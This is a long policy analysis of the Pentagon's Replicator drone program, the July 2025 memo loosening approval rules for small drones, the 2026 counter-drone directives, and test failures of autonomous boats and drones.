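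Where a service already had a contract for a drone, the department could order more under it without holding another competition. For drones not yet under contract, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) says it began planning public solicitations in late 2023, starting with aircraft. Under a procedure called a commercial solutions opening, DIU describes a problem, companies send short proposals, and it negotiates with the best of them. It usually pays through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules.

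Congress had already widened these powers in the defense policy acts for 2016 and 2017, and Greenwalt complained that officials had since hampered their use with the old procedures. Under them, companies still compete, but the government gives up some of its usual protections, such as the right to detailed cost records, and losing bidders have fewer ways to protest.

By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to more than 30, about three-quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry. More than 50 others were subcontractors. Those are respectable numbers for a quick competition, but they do not include how many firms competed for each contract.

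Secrecy lengthened the path to delivery. The team needed an official guide to which facts about Replicator were classified, but DIU had no authority to classify anything. The Strategic Capabilities Office, another part of the Pentagon, had to issue the guide, which wasn't ready until the spring of 2024. The department also reviewed each supplier's computer security, and strengthened it where necessary, before confirming the company's part in Replicator. This extra check was probably wise, because Chinese hackers would be interested in any company on the list.

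### The systems the Pentagon named

The department announced the two tranches in May and November 2024, months after Hicks had approved them. It named only a fraction of the companies. The table's entry for the Dive-LD comes from a press report, and the other entries come from Pentagon announcements.

| System | Maker | What it is | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | One-way attack munition | May 2024, first tranche |
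| Uncrewed boats | Not named | Surface vessels of several sizes | May 2024, first tranche |
| Counter-drone systems | Not named | Defenses against small drones | May 2024, first tranche |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Large underwater drone | August 2024, unconfirmed |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Drone launched from a tube | November 2024, with the second tranche |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small helicopter drone | November 2024, with the second tranche |
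| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small quadcopter | November 2024, with the second tranche |
| Control and communications software | Seven companies | Links for steering drones together | November 2024, with the second tranche |

The software, the most ambitious item in the table, was meant to let aircraft and boats from different makers share information and act as a group, even under jamming. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said they would collaborate "to create lethal effects". Clark had warned in 2023 that connecting the systems was Replicator's biggest problem and that the department was bad at it. He understood then that DIU planned to buy the vehicles and leave the services to link them.

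Hicks's decision to pay for the software centrally partly answered him, because no single service has much reason to pay for making its drones work with everyone else's. But the Pentagon chose the seven companies only about nine months before the deadline, which left little time to connect machines not designed to work together.

### The checks that remain out of sight

Public accounts explain how Replicator sped up meetings, funding and contracts, but they cover almost nothing about safety certification, the weapons legal review or operational testing. Hicks and Sherman list the testing community among the offices that shared responsibility for delivery, and they write that the team looked for money in testing and integration budgets as well as in the drones' own budgets.

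The fastest deliveries probably involved drones that had already passed some of these reviews under a service's own program. AeroVironment, for example, was making the Switchblade 600 before Replicator existed. This inference is weaker for drones that DIU brought in through new solicitations, and weaker still for the software. In the armored-truck program that Hicks and Sherman admire, the Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time. No public document confirms that Replicator did the same, but if it did, some troops received drones before testing was finished.

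There is no public evidence that the department waived a legal review or a test for Replicator, but it has not published evidence that it completed them all either. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed compliance with Directive 3000.09 as an open question for Congress.

### Hundreds or thousands

The first drones reached troops in May 2024, nearly nine months after the speech. Hicks did not say which ones or where they had gone, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says*. In January 2025, days before leaving office, she said Replicator was "on track to meet our stated goal". In June, Hegseth told senators it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands of systems, but gave no count.

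T.S. Allen, who had directed the effort at DIU until June 2025, gave the first public number a week before the deadline. He said at a Brookings Institution event that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported Allen's view that the goal was on track when he left. MeriTalk treated the same figures as major progress.

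Other accounts cited the figure of "hundreds" as evidence of failure. The Congressional Research Service attributed "only hundreds" to a former official, almost certainly Allen, since its brief links to the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors a more restrained foreign policy, then cited the Congressional Research Service against Hegseth's testimony. These accounts largely repeat one man's remark about the position in June rather than report separate findings.

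Separate reporting offers some support for this. Around the deadline, several current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of systems. The Washington Times (2025) reached the same conclusion in November, while noting that the exact number is classified. No official has given a higher figure, although the administration would have had good reason to announce it if it had passed the goal.

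Verdicts on Replicator differ mostly because some count the drones on order, which can total thousands, and others count the drones soldiers have, which number in the hundreds. Hicks had promised to "field" thousands, which in ordinary military usage means that troops have them. By that measure the Pentagon almost certainly missed the deadline. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, it would have had to deliver more drones in about ten weeks than in the previous 13 months. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether it did, and suggest that it may have reached the goal since.

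The late money and production delays are both likely reasons for the shortfall. Greenwalt estimates that setting up a production line takes 18 to 24 months, so a company that won a contract in early 2024 and needed a new line would have had it running between mid-2025 and early 2026. AeroVironment also reported in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had interrupted its manufacturing. Hicks and Sherman mention this but point out that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

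Some people in the drone business thought the target was too small. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, found that many of those working on Replicator from outside the Pentagon wanted more money and larger orders above all. The budget suggests the systems were not especially cheap. If "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, $1 billion works out at about $330,000 each, nearly ten times the price of a LUCAS. The $1 billion also covers boats and software, so the average for an aerial drone was probably lower.

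Supporters answer that Replicator was also meant to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. That was part of the plan from the beginning, but whether it succeeded is much harder to check. Hicks and Sherman think Replicator helped lay the foundation for Hegseth's memo and the Army's million-drone plan, but concede that it is too soon to judge. The memo and the Army plan also followed three years of war in Ukraine, which would have pushed the Pentagon toward cheap drones in any case.

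### Congress and secrecy

At the October 2023 hearing, Gallagher complained that two months had passed and neither Congress nor industry had any details. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted the department to explain in simple terms what Replicator was and how it would reach its goals. The approaching hearing had already prompted the department to start briefing members and experts.

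In December *Politico* quoted lawmakers and executives who found the plans "disorganized and confusing". At least three of the executives had attended a private meeting with Hicks a few days earlier. Christian Brose of Anduril, which later won Replicator orders, publicly told them to help or keep quiet. Gallagher was by then more positive, and said after a classified briefing that Replicator was "moving in the right direction".

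DIU officials later gave dozens of briefings, and the department sent Congress a classified spending plan in February 2024. The relevant committees therefore knew much more than the public. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described whether they had enough information as a key issue, but the complaints it cited seem to date from 2023. It suggested that Congress could require regular reports or ask its auditors for a review.

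Outsiders also cannot tell from the published list whether the chosen drones can fly far enough for the Pacific and cope with its weather, or how many people it would take to operate thousands of them. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation that covers whether the systems suit the region, and it was still open in January 2026.

Hicks wanted to keep the details from China, but secrecy reduced speed as well as accountability. Greenwalt pointed out that companies will not invest in factories until they have contracts and know what the Pentagon wants, and DIU wanted to announce more systems than the department allowed. Hicks and Sherman now think that disclosing the overall cost sooner might have prevented some of the criticism. That seems right, because Beijing would have learned very little from a total.

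### Greenwalt's case against the ordinary process

Greenwalt made the strongest argument for shortening the path. In his view, the Pentagon values compliance with its procedures more than time, and a weapon that arrives ten years late can lose a war as surely as one that does not work. Few reviewers are held accountable for such delays, so nothing in the system discourages them.

His main example is the Predator, the drone that preceded the Reaper. Abe Karem developed its forerunners in the 1980s, starting in a garage, with support from the Pentagon's research agency and outside the normal buying process. The Pentagon then failed to follow up, and Karem's company went bankrupt. Congress later set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The services fell far short of both targets.

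Greenwalt concluded that Replicator would "undoubtedly fail" unless it operated outside the acquisition and budgeting rules. He also wanted officials to sideline "the naysayers" for the moment so that troops could get new equipment quickly and test it themselves.

Replicator worked mostly within the system and fell short, which partly supports his argument. But his historical examples concern officials who did not want drones, so they do not show that testers or lawyers held up a drone the services were eager to buy. Hicks and Sherman attribute the delays to late budgets, the classification guide and the companies' computer security, which is a good reason to repair the budget process but little reason to cut tests. Their evidence is one-sided, though, because former officials writing about a classified effort might well leave out a dispute over safety.

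Greenwalt objected to "gotcha" oversight by testing and auditing offices, but he wanted constant feedback from the people using the weapons. He also opposed taking money from munitions to pay for Replicator, because the United States could already make those weapons.

### The transfer to DAWG

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that DAWG had taken over Replicator, partly because of delays. The technology had also run into trouble in trials. Hicks and Sherman describe the move as the end of DIU's planned two-year effort. Both explanations may be true, since a program that had clearly met its target would have been easier to leave with DIU.

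The department presented the change as a continuation of Replicator. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that month, "Replicator will continue." Admiral Paparo, whose command was Replicator's main customer, said in December that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were using its systems in exercises. By then, DAWG was also looking at larger drones.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described DAWG to Task & Purpose as a "pathfinder" that finds the best technology and works on connecting it. DIU had done a similar job, but DAWG's initial budget, for fiscal 2026, was less than half of what Replicator had planned to spend each year. Responsibility for the drones still on order moved with the program. The Pentagon has not said how many of them have arrived since, or how many it counts as Replicator's.

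## What the July 2025 memo changed

Replicator's team pushed a short list of drones through the existing rules as quickly as it could. In his memo of 10 July 2025, Hegseth instead changed the rules for all Group 1 and Group 2 drones, whichever unit wanted them and whichever company made them. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds and Group 2 drones weigh 21 to 55 pounds, so the change covers both quadcopters that fit in a backpack and small winged aircraft.

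Some of the instructions in the attachment took effect immediately. Many others required the services to rewrite their own rules, so what a unit can do now depends partly on how its service carried them out.

### The ban on Chinese parts

In 2018 the Pentagon stopped buying and flying commercial drones from any manufacturer because of cybersecurity concerns, according to a department statement that Military Online (2021) reposted. Congress then passed a narrower ban in section 848 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2020, which covers drones made in China or by companies based there. It also covers drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera), ground control systems or operating software, according to Janes (2019). Someone in China might use these components to collect pictures and locations or interfere with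 a flight.

Hegseth rescinded two policies on such purchases. The first was 2021 guidance on how to apply section 848. It appears to be the policy Hicks signed that September, two years before she announced Replicator. The Department of Defense's *Department Guidance on Procurement and Operation of DOD Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) presented her policy as a way to use commercial drones "more freely", because it defined a process for clearing trusted ones. The second, from October 2022, set out when units could buy small drones with a government purchase card, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo*. An unnamed military official told the publication that the two policies were burdensome and in some cases stricter than section 848. Congress had allowed more exceptions in 2023, but the Biden administration left the policies unchanged.

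If the official was right, Hegseth removed limits that Congress had never asked for. That is the best argument for this part of the memo, but the report gives no example of such a limit.

The legal ban still applies. Section 848, which Wifcon's *Prohibition on Operation or Procurement of Foreign-Made Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reproduces, begins "The Secretary of Defense may not operate", so it binds the official who signed the memo. Only Congress can repeal it. The American Security Drone Act, which became law on 22 December 2023, adds restrictions, including on the use of purchase cards, as GSA's *American Security Drone Act of 2023* explains. That act lapses on 22 December 2028, according to Nebraska Space Grant, but section 848, a separate law, would not lapse with it.

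Hegseth could delegate only the exceptions that Congress had written. He let commanders buy small amounts of banned equipment for research and training, and he allowed generals and admirals to buy it for counterterrorism, protective missions, electronic warfare and a few other uses. Any other waiver must come from the defense secretary or his deputy.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025), which put the memo into effect for Marines that November, warns commanders that they may be held responsible if they approve a drone that does not comply with the law. They have to judge compliance from whatever supply-chain information they can get. Colonels therefore have more freedom than before but also more personal risk, and few have staff who can trace where a circuit board came from.

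### Buying, flying and losing drones

Before a military unit uses a device with software, an official normally has to accept the remaining risk of hacking by granting an "authority to operate". Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains grant it for small drones. They may also buy, test and train with such drones, including laboratory prototypes and airframes that their own troops make. They can't pass these powers to lower-ranking officers, and the drones must stay in a "closed loop", cut off from the department's networks.

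The services have applied this differently. A Marine colonel who approves a drone must send the paperwork to headquarters, which tracks the approvals. In January 2026 the Army's chief information officer went further and dropped the requirement for drones that stay in a closed loop. The *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) defines the loop as the drone, its controller and any connected screens or other equipment. If any of these connects to the department's network, the drone needs both an authority to operate and a separate authority to connect. The guidance does not cover drones that collect intelligence.

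The other large change for units was in how the Pentagon classified drones as property. It used to classify every drone as nonexpendable, so losing one could set off a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL), even in a combat zone. If investigators found a soldier liable, the Army could dock the soldier's pay. The rule was meant to prevent the loss and theft of public property. But Colonel Nick Ryan told Breaking Defense that some units became reluctant to fly at all, and that soldiers called one model the "flying FLIPL" and left it on the shelf (*Pentagon's drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape*, 2025). Army officials said the old rules were more flexible than soldiers believed, so part of the problem may have been misunderstanding.

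Hegseth ordered the services to account for small drones as "consumable commodities", like ammunition. By the Marines' definitions, a commander accepts the loss of an "attritable" drone but intends to lose a consumable one. The Marines apply the new label only to drones that units buy or build for themselves. The scouting and supply drones that the Corps buys centrally keep a separate status, "High Probability of Loss". Marines must still report accidents that injure people or damage property, and the Corps must still count its drones every year.

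This is the easiest change in the memo to defend. A rule that keeps a $2,000 drone on a shelf protects the drone but prevents the training it was bought for. Other rules protect people who might be hurt in a crash.

### The Blue UAS List

DIU started the Blue UAS List in 2020 as a catalog of drones and parts that comply with the ban and have passed a cybersecurity check. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems, the military's usual term for drones.) A drone on the list comes with an authority to operate, and any unit may buy it. The old arrangement's weakness was that one small office decided what went on the list.

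Hegseth gave many more people the power to certify drones for the Pentagon's list of approved drones. After testing, the first general, admiral or civilian of equal rank in a unit's chain of command may approve a large purchase of American drones and certify them, using a checklist that DIU wrote. DIU, the services, Special Operations Command and two Pentagon offices may each, on its own, certify foreign drones and unfamiliar American ones with complex supply chains. They must respond to a submission within 14 days. Drones that troops build from parts on the list need no separate certification.

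A general who urgently wants a drone may therefore also be the person who certifies it. The checklist limits what he can overlook, and the deputy defense secretary has the final say on its contents. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which took over the list from DIU, is supposed to catch mistakes by checking samples afterward, an approach the memo calls "trust-but-verify". Troops may already be flying a bad supplier's drones by the time sampling identifies it.

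Companies can also go through an outside "recognized assessor". Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors* says the assessor checks who owns the maker and which country each critical component comes from. The maker hires the assessor and, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Firms Can Use Third-Party Assessors To Speed Blue UAS Compliance*, can pay for the assessment. Like financial auditors, assessors therefore face a temptation to please their clients. Under DIU the government still made the final decision on each drone, which is a sensible protection.

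It is uncertain how much faster the new system is. *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes a company that sent in its first papers in September 2025 and was one of the first to use an assessor under DCMA. The company's program manager said that the assessor and the agency cleared up questions about parts within days. The agency published this success story in late July 2026 but did not say when the company joined the list.

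### Safety approvals, ranges and training

Several other provisions concern safety. Hegseth set time limits for only two of the approvals in the table, for warheads and batteries.

| Subject | Risk | Old rule | New rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | An explosion while troops handle the drone | Weapons boards review requests to arm drones | Boards must respond within 30 days | The review |
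| Batteries | Fires in storage, in vehicles or on ships | Certification | Certification "should" take no more than a week | The certification |
| Airworthiness | Drones that fall on people or hit aircraft | Services clear aircraft for flight | Groups 1 and 2 exempt, "with few exceptions" | The exceptions, which each service defines |
| Radio frequencies | Interference with other units and civilians | Certification of equipment, then local permission | The Pentagon's chief information officer must "streamline" certification | Both steps, with no time limit |
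| Training | Operators who cannot control the drone | Joint minimum standards from 2009, updated in 2011 | Each service sets its own | The services' courses |
| Test ranges | Collisions and stray weapons | Local limits on airspace and live fire | Commanders must remove "inappropriate" limits; at least three national ranges | Federal aviation rules |

The 30-day limit on arming requests does not guarantee a decision, because a board can respond by asking for more data. The memo does not mention the weapons legal review, so it neither shortens the review for small drones nor exempts them from it.

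The airworthiness exemption is the boldest change because it covers such different machines. By the Marines' definition, a Group 2 drone can weigh 55 pounds and fly at up to 250 knots. At those limits, it carries about as much energy as a small car at 65 km an hour, while a pocket-sized quadcopter might only bruise someone. Hegseth saw a similar problem in Group 3, which runs from 56 to 1,319 pounds, and asked for a review because he thought the wide range was affecting how companies design drones. He did not ask for a review of Groups 1 and 2.

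The Marines kept many of the rules Hegseth allowed them to drop. Their drones still need a flight clearance from Naval Air Systems Command. Any Marine who passes the basic courses may fly a Group 1 drone, but outside special operations, only trained specialists may fly Group 2. The Marines also remind units that a drone's listing on the Blue UAS List does not give them permission to use radio frequencies. If the other services were as careful, the memo loosened the rules less than its wording suggests.

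Hegseth also added some checks. Services must set up teams to work out how an enemy would defeat the drones they develop, and the new Blue UAS List is supposed to show ratings from users. But he gave officials a strong incentive to hurry, because the department is to rate contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness", a list that omits safety and reliability.

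### One hundred drones for a battalion

Suppose an Army battalion wants 100 quadcopters with small warheads. In July 2025 the Army was looking for small attack drones that cost less than $2,000 each, so the order might come to about $200,000. The drone is American and has no banned parts, but it isn't yet on the Blue UAS List and its warhead hasn't been approved.

A battalion commander is usually a lieutenant colonel, one rank too low to use the memo's powers, so the request goes to the colonel who commands the brigade. A "large" order then goes to a general, but Hegseth did not define "large". The table compares the steps before and after the memo. Times marked "est." are rough, unofficial estimates.

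| Step | Before the memo | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy, with a check for banned parts | Officials above the brigade, or DIU through the list; 2–6 months (est.) | Brigade commander, perhaps a general; 1–4 weeks (est.) |
| Cybersecurity | Army authorizing official; 3–12 months (est.) | Not needed if the drone stays off the network |
| Airworthiness | Army airworthiness officials; 2–6 months (est.) | Exempt in most cases |
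| Radio frequencies | Pentagon and local spectrum managers; 3–9 months (est.) | Same offices; 1–6 months (est.) |
| Warhead | Weapons board; 3–12 months (est.) | Same board; response within 30 days |
| Battery | Service certifiers; 1–3 months (est.) | Same certifiers; target of a week |
| Weapons legal review | Senior Army lawyer; 1–3 months (est.) | Same lawyer; 1–3 months (est.) |
| Contract and delivery | Contracting officer and maker; 2–6 months (est.) | Same; 2–6 months (est.) |

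If all the reviews run at the same time and the contract follows, the battalion would wait about 5 to 18 months under the old rules and about 3 to 12 months under the memo. If the offices had worked one after another, the old path would have taken at least 17 months. On these estimates, the slowest remaining steps are the radio frequencies and the contract, and Hegseth set no time limit for either.

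The example changes if the Army has already cleared the drone and its warhead. *UAS Marketplace*, a page on the user-written IrregularChat Wiki, reports that the Army opened an online drone store in March 2026 with about 30 Group 1 and 2 systems from existing Army programs, the Blue UAS List and the Gauntlet competitions. For a fully cleared model, the battalion would mostly be waiting for the contract and delivery, as it would have before the memo. The memo therefore saves the most time on drones that nobody has reviewed yet, which are also the ones the Army knows least about.

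In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, worries that new weapons could reach the battlefield without any legal review when lower-level commanders buy drones. In each service, a senior lawyer chosen by the judge advocate general, the service's top uniformed lawyer, conducts these reviews centrally. Army rules call for one early in a purchase and a final one before fielding. The United States has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, though the Pentagon does not think customary international law requires it.

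Meier would let military lawyers nearer the front do the reviews, with help from the specialists, and would require a new review when troops change a weapon significantly. That requirement matters for the battalion because Hegseth wants front-line troops to be able to modify drones within 24 hours and swap their payloads. Adding a new kind of warhead might require a review, though adding a new camera should not. Local lawyers would be faster but also work for the commander who wants the drone, so the plan depends on how closely the specialists supervise them.

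### Money, parts, hacking and accidents

The memo came with no money. Hegseth wrote that new technologies need "new funding lines", but he created none, and told the services to budget for testing and training so that units would not have to use their operating funds. A colonel with permission to buy 100 drones still has to find $200,000. The Pentagon followed five months later with the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which the U.S. Army linked to the memo, but the program pays for a central purchase and gives colonels nothing to spend on drones they choose themselves. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, notes that the department is also buying a smaller number of far more expensive unmanned vehicles, which will presumably compete for the same budgets.

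Supplying parts is a harder problem, because an order to buy American drones does not create American factories. Hegseth asked for options within 30 days for loans, advance purchase commitments and other help for industry. But he also wanted units to buy in small lots every few months, so that no single company could lock the Pentagon in. Although this is good for competition, companies want firm contracts before they build a production line, as Greenwalt warned about Replicator.

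The section 848 ban on Chinese parts covers electronics and software but not motors or batteries, according to the list in Janes, so a drone can comply and still depend on China for its motors and batteries. The ban reduces the risk of spying but does little to secure the supply of drones in a war.

The Army acknowledges in its guidance that buying networked small drones quickly and in large numbers will require it to "assume more cybersecurity risk". The closed loop keeps a compromised drone from infecting the Army's network, but it does not stop an enemy from jamming the drone, taking over its control link or watching its video. This risk may be acceptable for a drone that flies for 20 minutes and then explodes. It is more serious for a scouting drone whose pictures could reveal where the unit is.

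Keeping drones off the department's network also makes them less useful. Without the extra approvals, a drone cannot send video over the network to a headquarters or an artillery battery, and CNAS found that drones in recent wars did the most damage by finding targets for other weapons. Hegseth also wants troops to collect data every day so that engineers can retrain the drones' software overnight. That will be harder with drones that are not allowed on the network, though someone could carry the data out on a disk.

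The best answer to the memo's critics on accidents is that Hegseth kept the board that reviews warheads, the riskiest part of an attack drone. He also limited colonels to non-lethal drones when they test autonomous ones. Testing has to show how well the small drones work in the hands of ordinary troops, and faster software updates make that harder. Hegseth wants crews to be able to install new software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval. The check looks for hostile or vulnerable code and would not necessarily catch an update that made the drone fly badly.

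### Which deadlines the Pentagon met

DefenseScoop's *Hegseth directive on ‘unleashing U.S. military drone dominance’* (2025) lists the memo's main deadlines. The 30-, 60- and 90-day deadlines below run from 10 July 2025.

| Deadline | Task | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | Options for financing American drone makers | Unclear |
| 1 September 2025 | Experimental drone units in four services | Unclear |
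| 8 September 2025 | Programs that drones could replace | Unclear |
| 8 October 2025 | At least three national ranges for drone training | Unclear |
| 1 January 2026 | Transfer of the Blue UAS List to DCMA | Met early |
| End of 2026 | Cheap drones for every squad | Not yet due |
| 2027 | Drones in all major training events | Not yet due |
| End of 2027 | "Domain dominance" in small drones | Not yet due |

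ExecutiveGov's *DIU Transfers Blue UAS Cleared List to DCMA* reported that the agencies finished the transfer ahead of time. The list's new website went live on 3 December 2025 (McNabb, 2025, *DCMA’s US-X Launches Blue List UAS Website*). By then, DIU had added 81 companies to the list (DIU, 2025). The memo promised to approve "hundreds" of American products, but the number of companies does not show how many products were approved.

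Inside Unmanned Systems' *Blue UAS Moves Out of DIU to DCMA, New Portal Launches* quotes Sonya Ebright, DCMA's acting director, as saying the list was "already transforming our warfighting capability", a large claim given that the portal had just opened.

Most of the early deadlines required an internal paper or decision, which a service could deliver without changing much for its troops. The deadline for equipping squads matters more because the drones can be counted. Breaking Defense gave that deadline as the end of fiscal 2026 (30 September), but the memo's wording is "by the end of 2026". The last goal, dominance, has no number, so the Pentagon will be able to claim it at almost any time.

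The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which Hegseth ordered on 29 June, returned to central control several decisions that the 2025 memo had given to colonels and the services. The portfolio manager now sets safety certification standards for the small drones as well as for Group 3, runs all the online drone stores and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The order does not revoke the colonels' powers, but the manager could bring back something like the old airworthiness rules, or loosen the ones the Marines kept.

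### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

By then Hegseth was taking a similar approach to weapons that stop drones, especially over bases and infrastructure in the United States. On 8 December 2025 he replaced about ten older memos on the subject with one, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS means counter-drone). On 28 September 2026 he signed "Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty". The Pentagon published it on 2 October (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

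The older memo had exempted small drones from some reviews and changed who approved others. In the new one, Hegseth kept the reviews but, to speed them up, set a 10-day target for legal reviews and banned repeating a safety review without a material change. The ban applies only if the system, its configuration and its use are the same, according to the Pentagon's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried. He also ordered a single cybersecurity process that should cut the wait for tested systems from months to days or weeks. If an office has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office.

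The chief information officer had 30 days to review the approval process for radio frequencies and recommend ways to speed it up. Approvers are also to grant interim or conditional permission when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. They must use clearances and test results from other services and agencies. ExecutiveGov adds that non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review.

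The ban on repeat reviews is probably the most useful of these. If the Army has established that an interceptor is safe to store and launch, the Air Force learns little by checking the same interceptor again. The difficulty is how to interpret the word "material". An interceptor that is safe in a desert may be dangerous next to an airport, but the rule should allow for this because it applies only to the same use. The 10-day target is less strict than it looks, because the count starts only when the lawyers have their information. The target applies to counter-drone weapons, not to the attack drones in the battalion example.

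Hegseth also told approvers to treat delay as an operational risk, which is sound because a base without defenses is exposed every day that the paperwork takes. The memo reasonably directs commanders to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using the weapon. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which wants the weapons fielded. The published terms require no similar explanation for an approval, so a busy reviewer with doubts has a reason to approve.

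In February 2026, border officers near El Paso, Texas, mistook metallic party balloons for a drug cartel's drones and shot them down with a laser on loan from the Pentagon, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. A longer safety review of the laser might not have prevented the officers' mistake. The September memo leaves the rules on when to fire unchanged and does not permit anyone to compromise public safety.

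Slow reviews were not the only obstacle to defending bases. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that as of May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the services kept separate, conflicting lists of the sites that the counter-drone law covers. Faster approval of an interceptor does not help a commander who cannot tell whether the law covers the base.

On 5 November 2026 Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the memo. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). According to a footnote, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the portfolio manager's programs. In the September version, this lawyer was to receive completed legal reviews and help coordinate a review before fielding. The services now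 send their completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the corrected copy omits the line about the fielding review.

The Pentagon did not explain the change. The reason may only be that the post was vacant or that the general counsel did not want it. The services' lawyers still write the reviews and apply the same law. But the reviews now pass through an adviser at the organization responsible for fielding the weapons quickly, and a lawyer there who raises a problem will do so under a 10-day target.

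## How the drones were tested

Safety boards and military lawyers can judge much about a weapon from its design and its maker's data. Operational testers want to know how well it works against jamming and decoys when ordinary troops use it, and whether those troops can store, carry and launch it without hurting themselves. They also need enough flights to catch faults that appear once in 50 launches, or only after six months in a shipping container.

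The strictest legal testing requirement applies to major programs, generally those that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop or several billion to buy. They may not go into full-rate production until they have finished operational testing. The $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which buys drones that already exist, probably falls below those thresholds. Replicator spread its money over many separate systems, so few of them are likely to have counted as major.

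Other buying routes postpone the full operational test. Under "middle tier" acquisition, a service builds prototypes or fields a nearly finished design within about five years and skips many of the usual steps. The Pentagon's independent test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but in February 2026 it was still overseeing only a small fraction of them. The "other transaction" agreements that DIU uses, including for the Gauntlets, do not themselves require a full operational test either, though a service can still run one.

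Cheap drones may change too fast for a long test to be worthwhile. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told a hearing in March 2026 that Ukrainian makers revise their drones every two weeks (DroneXL, 2026). At that pace, a test result may describe a version that troops no longer have. Long tests are easier to justify for a multimillion-dollar boat with people nearby.

### Failures in trials

In July 2025, a month before Replicator's deadline, the Navy ran a test off California to showcase its autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials worked on a software fix, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat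 capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. This is roughly the integration problem that Bryan Clark had warned Congress about in 2023. DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the testing as "competitive and iterative".

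In an earlier Navy exercise, in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, stopped because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a hostile blog post about the same report, adds that crews were still towing boats ashore at 9 the next morning and that four sailors took the unusual step of putting warnings into the Navy's follow-up report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a much better response to a software fault than accelerating, but a dozen stalled boats at night are still a hazard.

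The Pentagon has never named the boats it bought under Replicator, so it has not confirmed that any of these were among them. The link through the software is firmer, because Anduril and L3Harris were two of the seven companies the Pentagon picked in November 2024 to supply Replicator's control and communications software.

Anduril's drones also failed in tests. In November 2025 an Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after a military plane released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiraled down in another test soon after, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which carries the opening of a Reuters report on an Air Force test summary. The Altius family has several models, and it is unclear whether either drone was the Altius-600, which the Pentagon named under Replicator.

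An Anduril Ghost-X drone fell in uncontrolled flight during Army training near Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The Pentagon had announced the model as part of Replicator about two months earlier. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, The Defense Post reports. The company had released the Ghost-X in late 2023 because the earlier Ghost had struggled with Russian jamming in Ukraine.

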